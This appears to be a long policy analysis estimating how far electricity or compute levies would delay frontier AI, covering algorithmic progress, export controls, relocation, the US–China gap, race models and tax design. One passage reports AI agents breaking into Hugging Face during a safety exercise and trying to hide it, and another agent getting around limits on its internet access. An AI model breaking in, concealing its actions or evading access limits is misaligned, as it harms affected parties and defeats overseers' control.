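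Better methods would keep models improving even if training compute stopped growing. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year, so the progress that usually takes a year would take about 22 months. Across their range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, it would take between 13 months and five and a half years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software.

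### Research needs computing too

These shorter delays assume that methods would improve just as quickly with less computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much each one reduced the computing needed. Most reduced it by less than half, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold.

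They then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the much larger models of 2023, they estimated that methods as a whole had become 3,360 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of data. Both changes help more when a developer uses more compute.

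If most gains work this way, some apparent progress in methods comes from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They also suspect that researchers with little compute would miss important ideas, because some help only at large scale. But their largest test model had just 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way, and they studied no methods introduced after 2023.

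Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea, in which capability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is greater than *T*, better methods don't help until compute catches up. The delay then depends only on how fast compute grows, so the 7-cent levy causes a delay of 17 days again instead of 9.

Compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the 5.5% cut from this levy would leave a developer with the compute it would have had 17 days earlier. Even if progress in methods depended entirely on compute, the delay would be no longer than 17 days unless the levy also reduced the growth rate.

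Barnett is less convinced that research needs so much compute. Even a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he cataloged. But this counts every innovation equally. If a few large ones produce most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a cap could allow half of all innovations and still prevent most of the progress. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which may depend less on scale. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

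### When AI systems do the research

Research could depend more on computing as AI systems take over work from people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. When AI does the work, less computing means less research labor as well as fewer experiments.

It is unclear whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this with data from AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In one, researchers can easily replace compute. In the other, which allows for experiments that need to grow along with frontier AI models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu had little data, and Cunningham and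 colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI that replaces human researchers, leaves the role of experiments to future work.

If extra researchers can replace experiments, AI might improve itself faster and faster even without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would begin if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. The survey probably overstates the effect, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

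Such an acceleration would make a levy less effective. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, cutting it in half delays new capabilities by 3.6 months. If it grows a thousandfold, the same cut delays them by only five weeks. A levy might still help prevent the acceleration if experiments turned out to be the bottleneck, but it would have to be large enough to noticeably reduce the number of experiments.

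### What chip export controls show

The closest thing to an experiment with less computing is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) forecast that if the controls worked as well as possible, they could make training about ten times as expensive for Chinese developers by 2027. He expected those developers to lag frontier models by two to three years. This fits his estimate that methods double in efficiency every eight to nine months, a rate that would offset a tenfold increase in cost in 27 to 30 months.

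An electricity levy would have to be almost $11 per kilowatt-hour to raise the example site's costs tenfold. If a tenfold increase delays new capabilities by only two or three years, a levy of a few cents is unlikely to delay them much.

Chinese developers have sometimes caught up much faster than Scharre forecast. DeepSeek seemed to approach the performance of OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if training methods become several times more efficient each year and DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. ChinaTalk found that American data centers are still much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones. Export controls may therefore have raised costs even where they didn't cause a long delay.

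The effect of chip export controls on Chinese developers is a poor test of how much a levy would slow the frontier. A Chinese developer can train its model on the outputs of an American one, a method called distillation, and so benefit indirectly from chips it isn't allowed to buy. If every leading developer had less computing, none of them would have a better model to copy. The same cut in computing could therefore delay the leaders more than it would delay a follower.

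It is also hard to tell how much computing Chinese developers lost. They could use smuggled chips, rent computing abroad or buy Chinese chips, and the controls gave Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to improve theirs. A short lag could mean that computing matters less than expected, or that developers got more of it than the controls were meant to allow. Some developers might have been behind even without the controls, because American companies started earlier and had more money.

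Barnett thinks Chinese developers already have enough hardware for most current research on methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that even the strictest controls wouldn't stop progress, but predicts that they would slow work on methods whose full benefit appears only at large scale. DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether controls would slow this work, because a company can copy such a method after someone else has paid to test it.

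### Delay now or more time later

Someone who fears dangerous AI may care less about when it arrives than about how long people have to study models that are almost dangerous. felipecalerof distinguishes between delaying all progress by the same amount, which leaves that period as long as before, and slowing the pace of progress, which lengthens it.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and preparation is most useful while effective compute is between 100 and 1,000 times today's level. Without a levy, developers would enter that range in two years and spend a year in it.

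| Policy | Months until developers enter the range | Months until they leave it | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Constant levy that halves computing | 27.6 | 39.6 | 12 |
| The same levy, repealed when developers enter the range | 27.6 | 36 | 8.4 |
| Levy that starts at that point and rises to keep growth at fivefold a year | 24 | 41.2 | 17.2 |

The constant levy adds no time inside the range. Repealing it early shortens that time, because developers can suddenly make fuller use of chips and methods that have kept improving (the overhang). In the table, developers are assumed to catch up completely before they leave the range, while felipecalerof expects them to recover only part of the lost time. The rising levy adds about five months, but at the example site it would have to reach about $2 per kilowatt-hour by the end.

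A large overhang also makes restraint harder to enforce. A developer that breaks the rules can gain more, and companies with less money can reach the forbidden level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this could eventually make limits on computing unworkable. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and methods improve threefold a year, another developer could train an equally capable one with about 3,700 chips in three years. If methods improved 60-fold a year, it would need less than one chip. A levy that exempts small amounts of research computing would miss more and more dangerous work unless the government kept lowering the exemption threshold.

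A long period of restraint might slow the growth of the overhang. Chipmakers learn by making chips and spread their costs over large sales, so felipecalerof thinks years of lower demand would slow hardware progress too. He adds that a chip shortage would also limit the overhang, but a small levy would cause little delay during a shortage.

A levy that gave people more time to prepare could still do harm if nobody used that time well. felipecalerof warns that the longer developers hold nearly dangerous models, the more chances thieves have to steal them and the more time others have to build their own.

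## Whether development would move abroad or rivals would catch up

A levy could make computing much more expensive in one country without delaying new capabilities worldwide. American developers might build their next data centers abroad, or Chinese developers that pay no levy might overtake them. Politicians who fear either result may also refuse to pass a levy.

ITIF expects a tax to push AI development abroad. It says AI companies are already looking abroad because American politicians are resisting construction, and it names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that want the business. If ITIF is right, these companies would continue the same research in other countries. But ITIF doesn't estimate how much computing a tax would move.

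Senator John Fetterman rejected the Sanders moratorium on construction, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China," according to the Los Angeles Times. A ban is much harsher than any levy now in force, but any restriction that covers American companies and not Chinese ones raises the same concern.

President Trump combined the two worries in November 2026 while urging the Senate to pass an energy bill. "China will take any Data Center that we don't want," he said, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Taken literally, this is unlikely, because American export rules keep the best chips out of China. But such fears can still block a law. The same story reports that the bank ING thinks sweeping federal limits on data centers are unlikely while Trump is in office, because his administration considers the sites essential for competing with China. Democrats will control both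 houses of Congress in 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Where data centers and miners have gone

The Nordic tax changes were too small to show how much AI computing a heavy levy would drive away. Better evidence comes from bans and from other industries.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and it approved only a few when it resumed in 2022. In neighboring Johor, Malaysia, capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, counting sites still planned or under construction, according to the market researcher DC Byte. Singapore kept its existing data centers but lost much of the growth. Johor would have gained some of those sites anyway, because it had cheap land and power during a worldwide boom.

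Bitcoin miners moved much faster. When China banned mining in 2021, its share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to zero in July, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates. By the end of August, the American share had risen from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. The network's total computing power fell by about half, then recovered within roughly six months. Some miners had secretly stayed in China, and its measured share was back above 20% by September.

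Kazakhstan then began charging its miners an extra 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of a US cent, in January 2022. Its share fell to 13% that month. But the government was also cutting off miners' power during a winter shortage, which probably mattered much more than such a small charge.

Few businesses can relocate as easily as cryptocurrency miners, who can unplug their machines, ship them in containers and earn the same coins anywhere with cheap power. A frontier AI data center is harder to move because it needs a specialized building, liquid cooling and fast connections between thousands of chips.

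Heavy industry is at the other extreme. Economists who study carbon prices measure leakage, the share of a domestic cut in emissions that reappears abroad. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies, mostly simulations, and found that leakage averaged 14%, or 6% when the taxing countries also charged for the carbon in imports. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage from European manufacturing after the European Union began pricing carbon, but the price was low for most of that period and many factories received free permits.

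AI computing probably falls between miners and steelworks. The next table shows how leakage would weaken a 30-cent levy, which by the earlier estimate would cut computing by 20% if none of it moved abroad. The table assumes that without the levy, developers would have kept all their computing in the taxing country.

| Share of the cut that reappears abroad | Fall in developers' total computing | Delay |
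|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 68 days |
| 14%, the average for carbon | 17% | 58 days |
| 50% | 10% | 32 days |
| 80% | 4% | 12 days |

### What keeps frontier sites in place

If building abroad meant opening six months later, the developer of the example site would need almost seven years of savings from avoiding a 7-cent levy to cover the cost of the delay. Avoiding a 60-cent levy would cover it in less than ten months. Developers may therefore pay a levy that is too small to slow them, but move abroad to avoid one large enough to do so.

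The same reasoning favors moving abroad if another country can supply power sooner. Faster access to power is much of the Gulf's appeal, along with its governments' willingness to invest. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, even though there was no American levy to avoid.

American developers can't move to the Gulf without their government's help, because exporters need a license to send the most advanced chips there. The government could refuse licenses to companies avoiding a levy, or grant them only if the companies paid it. Such rules can work. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the United States tightened its rules on this in autumn 2026. Data centers in the region then had more capacity than they could rent out, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases, according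 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Foreign sites are also a security risk. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole product, and a host government can enter a building more easily than a foreign spy can. But the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out other governments' spies even at home, so the risk of theft abroad may not deter these companies as much as it should.

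Computing for research is easier to move abroad than computing that serves customers. An engineer in San Francisco can run an experiment on chips in Brazil and read the results the next morning, while a customer wants an answer in seconds. A levy on research computing alone would thus be easier to avoid by moving the work abroad, unless the law taxed American companies on the computing they use anywhere in the world.

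### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models they can copy.

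China appears much closer on other measures. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in July 2026, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, though China Daily is a state newspaper. China could still be a long time behind with a gap of only a few percentage points if both countries' models score near the maximum on a test. The gap was larger on another index in late November, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, partly because the index's publisher had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

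Rankings can also change within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The gap also varies by skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This comparison is more informative than a general ranking for someone who fears cyberattacks.

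This evidence most reasonably suggests a lead of about half a year. That fits the "six- to nine-month lead" that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Sacks concluded that every month counts, but someone who wants to slow AI could argue that the same lead leaves time to do so.

### Whether China would slow down too

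In response to Fetterman's worry, the AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese developers rely on distillation and on methods that American companies discovered, so they would improve more slowly with less to copy. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Slowing at home could therefore gain at most about a year, unless China chose to slow as well. If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

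ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk adds that developers who are behind save money in other ways, such as buying training data months later at a much lower price. Ideas spread quickly even without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 seven months after its release, with little public information.

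It is harder to say how long China would take to catch up after a halt. The gap is usually measured by the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the time China would need to reach today's frontier is a forecast and much less certain. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and kept improving as fast as American developers had, they would catch up in seven months. At 58% of that speed, they would take a year.

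Chinese developers would probably slow down after an American halt, but not right away, because they could still copy the models that American companies had already released. They normally match a new American model about seven months after its release, partly by copying it. During those months they can also learn from newer American models, which they couldn't do during a halt, so they would probably take between seven months and a year to match the last public American model. Matching unreleased models would take longer, and ChinaTalk estimates that these add about two months to the American lead.

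Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million interactions with its models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, though whether it is fair doesn't affect how much it contributes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that distillation can improve models only so far and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations. If Chan is right about its limits, China depends less on American progress than the AI Futures Project assumes.

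American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection in coding, because customers can still see the code and the actions the model takes. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing it, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

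None of the levies under discussion would halt AI development. If every doubling of computing is worth the same amount of time, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that American developers would lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their computing. A 60-cent levy, which would cut computing by a third, would shorten the lead by about two months, and a 7-cent levy by about eight days. The levies that politicians have proposed would therefore hardly slow AI or affect the race with China. A levy that rose steeply every year could eventually eliminate the lead.

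China's large electricity supply gives its AI developers only a limited advantage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips rather than power. An American electricity tax would make power in China cheaper by comparison, but it would not give Chinese developers more chips.

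### Why a developer won't slow down alone

Suppose two American developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the table shows the outcome's value to developer A, then its value to developer B. The units are invented, and the values account for each company's own share of the danger.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

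Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 4 each, although both would prefer the 8 they could get by slowing together. A levy that costs any racing developer 3 solves this. Racing is then worth 7 against a slow rival and 1 against a racing one, while slowing is worth 8 and 2, so each company does better by slowing and neither falls behind.

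Now suppose B is a Chinese developer that pays no levy. B still races, but the levy makes racing worth only 1 to A, so A slows and receives 2. Without the levy, A would have received 4, so a government that cares mainly about A's position won't impose it. The Chinese government can make the same calculation about its own developer. If both governments charged the levy, both companies would slow and each would receive 8.

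The argument depends on the values assigned to each outcome. Suppose racing while the rival slows were worth 7 instead of 10, because it might still cause a catastrophe. Each side would then prefer to slow if it was sure the other would, and inspections might be enough without penalties. If both sides racing were worth only 1, slowing alone would be better than joining the race. People who disagree about whether the United States should slow unilaterally often disagree about which of these games it is playing.

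*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race to build AI affects safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI then has a probability *s* of working without disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and the losers each receive 1 − *e*. If there is one, everyone receives nothing. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much each team minds losing to another.

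If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader chooses

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

A follower that accepts defeat can expect a reward of *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which makes its expected reward just below *s* − *Δ* too. It will do this if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't be safer than *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken.

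In one hypothetical case, enmity is 0.5, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and a levy lowers the capability of any team that pays it by 0.1.

| Who loses capability | Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 20% |
| Both teams lose 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Only the leader loses 0.1 | 0.3 | 40% |
| The leader loses 0.1, and a follower that copies it loses 0.05 | 0.35 | 30% |

A levy on the leader alone doubles the danger in this example, while an equal levy on both leader and follower leaves it unchanged. If the follower relies on copying, as the AI Futures Project thinks China does, the levy on the leader alone adds half as much danger. A levy can't bring any benefit in this model because extra time has no value in it. If a slower race let researchers find easier ways to make AI safe, even a levy on the leader alone might reduce the danger.

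More teams and greater enmity between them can also increase the risk in this model. So can information about where each team stands, because it gives teams more reason to cut safety by just enough to win. If this holds outside the model, better measurements of China's progress won't necessarily make the race safer.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This largely fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a developer with a small lead would lose it by being very cautious.

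Companies did make shorter pauses. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

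These pauses are evidence that companies can show some restraint despite competition. But most lasted only weeks, and the companies paused because their own systems had misbehaved, which could have lost them customers or led to lawsuits. The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would give up months of progress to reduce a danger that falls mainly on other people.

Several companies have asked for a slowdown that includes their rivals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its main point. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators at the companies, then coordinating within the industry and eventually between countries. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible.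 Stricter export controls would help extend the lead and would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

Qian doubts that any lead would be enough. People in Washington said they would feel more comfortable slowing down if the United States were further ahead, but none of those Qian asked could say how far. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its electricity supply or its engineers, even while Chinese models stay months behind. If so, a larger measured lead might not make Congress more willing to pass a levy.

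The employees' open letter, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, also called for "an international effort". So far, neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to slow down, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

The United States and China are at least talking about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's account also mentions a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the countries to compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

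These accounts don't mention taxes or limits on computing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the countries may not allow much more than the summit's modest results. China is close enough to the frontier to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to agree to stop trying. VOA notes that even the incident channel requires each government to first make its own companies report accidents.

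### A minimum levy in several countries

Countries could remove much of the incentive to relocate by agreeing on a minimum levy, similar to the way many have agreed to tax large companies' profits at 15% or more. They would need a way to check that each country was charging it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* identifies computing as one of the most promising things to inspect. Frontier AI needs large sites that are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Tamper-detecting meters could report how much power the chips use, which would be enough for a common electricity tax but not for a tax on research. For more sensitive work, the board suggests data centers that rival countries build and guard together. Some experts think hardware for checking what chips do could be ready for mass production in two years, while others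 think checks between rival governments are impossible.

A levy is also harder to verify than a cap, which would only require inspectors to measure computing. A government that charges its developers $1 billion can return the money to them through subsidies, cheap loans or purchases. Inspectors would see the right amount on the electric bill, but developers would buy as much computing as before. This would be especially easy in China, where the state controls the large power companies and banks.

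A country could also charge for foreign computing at its border, as the European Union does for the carbon in imported steel and cement. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on computing in a country with a 5% levy, then sells the resulting model in a country with a 20% levy. The second country could charge the 15-point difference, or $1.5 billion. But if only a tenth of the model's sales are there, a proportional charge would be $150 million, which adds 1.5% to the cost of the computing.

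A border charge would work better on American developers in the Gulf than on Chinese ones, because there is no sale to tax when a company downloads a free model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and most of them let anyone download their best models for free. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase already use Chinese models on local servers, El Financiero reports.

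China would therefore need its own reasons to join. It has far less computing than the United States, so agreeing to a levy at the same percentage would mean accepting that it stays behind. The United States could offer it more chips in return, but that would shrink the lead that makes American politicians willing to consider a slowdown. An agreement would appeal more to China if it expected American companies to extend their lead soon by automating their research.

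The Chinese government may also come to fear Chinese models. The co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. The White House began approving frontier models before release because it feared what Mythos could do to computer security, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the Chinese government will react similarly. If it did, both governments would already be restraining their own developers, which could be a starting point for an agreement.

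The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, and possibly decades, while it expects slowing at home to gain only one year. But a long agreement could also let an enormous amount of computing build up, so development could accelerate very quickly if the agreement collapsed. To discourage either side from breaking it, the group proposes that each be able to destroy the other's computing.

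## What a levy would need in order to slow the frontier

A government can start from the delay it wants and work backwards to the levy rate. Suppose it wants a one-year delay, developers' computing triples every year, and their elasticity of demand is 1. Developers must then buy only a third as much computing as they otherwise would, so the levy has to triple the cost of computing. The example site costs about $1.20 for every kilowatt-hour it uses. The levy therefore has to add $2.40 per kilowatt-hour, about 29 times the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumes for the electricity itself.

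For other delays and elasticities, the required levy is

$$\text{levy}=c\,\left(g^{D/e}-1\right),$$

where *c* is the $1.20, *g* is the yearly growth factor of 3, *D* is the delay in years and *e* is the elasticity. The percentages in the table show how much the cost of computing has to rise, which is also the rate that a tax on all computing expenses would need.

| Delay | If *e* = 0.3 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 2 |
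|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 43 cents (36%) | 11.5 cents (10%) | 5.6 cents (5%) |
| Six months | $6.30 (520%) | 88 cents (73%) | 38 cents (32%) |
| Twelve months | $45 (3,800%) | $2.40 (200%) | 88 cents (73%) |

These rates assume that operators pass on the whole levy, that each unit of computing keeps using the same amount of electricity, and that the elasticity is the same at every price. The last assumption can't hold for the $45 levy, because developers would have to spend 13 times as much to get a third of the computing, and they would run out of money long before that. Their demand would become more responsive as the price rose, so a lower rate would be enough, though nobody knows how much lower. On the other hand, the table doesn't include improvements in methods. If methods improved threefold a year regardless of the levy, a one-year delay with an elasticity of 1 would take $9.60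 per kilowatt-hour.

Virginia's 1.1 cents is about a fifth of the smallest levy in the table. Some federal proposals would add more. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a 10% excise on data centers' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Moreno would tax away the full value of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data center. The Biden administration proposed taxing cryptocurrency miners 30% of their electricity costs, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at Epoch AI's price.

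| Levy | Rise in the cost of computing | Delay if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | 0.9% | 3 days |
| Senate Finance Democrats' tax, at 2% of gross receipts | 2.0% | 7 days |
| Biden's crypto-mining rate, if it applied to AI | 2.1% | 7 days |
| Moreno's tax, in a state that waives a 6% sales tax on equipment | 4.5% | 15 days |
| Gallego's tax | 11% | 35 days |

The table assumes that operators respond to the two taxes on receipts by raising prices enough to keep the same after-tax income. Gallego's tax would probably leave them little choice. The Cato Institute (2026) uses a model by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, in which a $1 billion data center has $220 million in revenue and a pretax profit of 15%, or $33 million. Gallego's tax would take $22 million of that profit, and the data center already owes 24% to 80% of its profit in other taxes, depending on its location.

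### Taxing research and sparing everyone else

A levy of $2.40 per kilowatt-hour on all data centers would be absurd. A data center that stores hospital records and draws one megawatt all year would owe $21 million. A levy large enough to delay frontier AI by a year must fall mainly on research computing, or it will put much of the ordinary computing industry out of business first.

A levy on research computing alone also gives developers a reason to move chips from experiments to paying customers. Under a general levy, which raises the cost of both research and serving customers, a developer can protect its research by cutting free access. Demand for research computing is therefore likely to be more elastic under the narrower levy, so the government can probably get the same delay with a lower rate.

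Developers would call their research something else to avoid the levy. American tax law already offers a partial check, because companies can claim a research credit for some of the computing they rent. A developer that claimed the credit for chips used for research could not easily say that the same chips were serving customers that year. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury to examine reports that companies were claiming the credit for data-center costs, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Senator Wyden's draft would deny data centers the credit, which would save money but remove one of the few reasons developers have to report research as research.

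A threshold should spare small users, and most existing drafts base it on the building's size. Virginia's law applies to facilities with equipment for at least one megawatt. A House bill on depreciation starts at 50 megawatts, and Wyden's rule on real estate trusts at 25, according to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*. But size is a poor guide to who uses a building, because a large one may hold hundreds of small companies' websites, and a developer could spread its experiments over many small ones.

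The August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff contains a better model, though the staff wrote it for another purpose. It proposes special rules for any company that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services, so the test applies to the customer instead of the building. Anthropic would exceed that threshold several times over, while almost no hospital or start-up would come near it. To slow the frontier, the only change needed would be to count research spending instead of all spending.

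### What the crypto-mining tax covered

The closest federal precedent is the Digital Asset Mining Energy excise tax, which the Biden administration proposed in 2023. The White House (2023) said its primary goal was to make cryptocurrency miners pay their fair share of the costs they impose on communities and the environment. The Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration’s Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) also lists as a reason for the tax that it "could reduce mining activity".

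The Treasury's version would have started at 10% of the cost of electricity and risen to 30% in the third year. A miner that leased computers would still have had to report the value of the electricity the owner used to run them and pay tax on it. Firms with their own power plants would have paid 30% of their estimated electricity costs.

Estimating those costs would have led to disputes. If officials decided that a miner's own gas power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would be 1.5 cents, compared with 2.5 cents for a miner that bought power at 8.34 cents. A charge per kilowatt-hour doesn't require a cost estimate. The Virginia General Assembly's text taxes self-supplied power at the full 1.1 cents, including power from plants elsewhere that can deliver to the data center without going through a utility. Operators report their own generation to the state's environmental agency every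 quarter, and the agency checks the reports with the utility regulator. A federal levy could copy these rules almost word for word. Without them, developers could avoid the levy by generating power with their own gas turbines.

The rule on leased computers would be harder to copy. A mining machine only mines, so its electricity is easy to assign. A cloud company's chips may work for several customers in a day, and one customer may use them for both research and service. The cloud company would have to report each customer's chip-hours, and each customer would have to report what it used them for.

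Congress never passed the proposed 30% tax on Bitcoin mining. Republicans kept it out of the 2023 deal that raised the federal debt limit, and Representative Warren Davidson called blocking new taxes "one of the victories", according to *Plan for 30% tax on Bitcoin mining appears dead* (Roberts, 2023). The Biden administration had expected the tax to raise only $3.5 billion over ten years, so dropping it gave up little revenue. The administration proposed it again in 2024, without success.

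The government also knew very little about the mining it wanted to tax. An early Department of Energy estimate put miners' share of American electricity use between 0.6% and 2.3% (Fortune, 2024). Officials planned an emergency survey of miners but dropped it after a court battle, according to Blockworks' *US Treasury once again proposes new crypto tax rules to “modernize” code*. Data on research computing are no better, and a levy on it would need clear legal authority to demand records well before the first bill is due.

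### Internal sales, foreign sites and space

Wyden released draft text for his data-center tax on October 23, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft leaves the tax rates blank but would set a higher one for data centers that the largest cloud companies use. The staff's white paper explains how the staff would stop companies from avoiding the tax.

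When a company such as Google trains a model in its own data center, there is no sale to tax, so the staff would calculate a minimum taxable amount. They would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages, electricity and similar expenses, and a markup for profit. The operator would owe tax on this amount or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. Epoch AI's original site, which is about a fifth smaller than the example site, costs $8.5 billion a year. If all of that counted and the markup were 15%, the minimum would be about $9.8 billion, and a 2% tax on it would be about $196 million.

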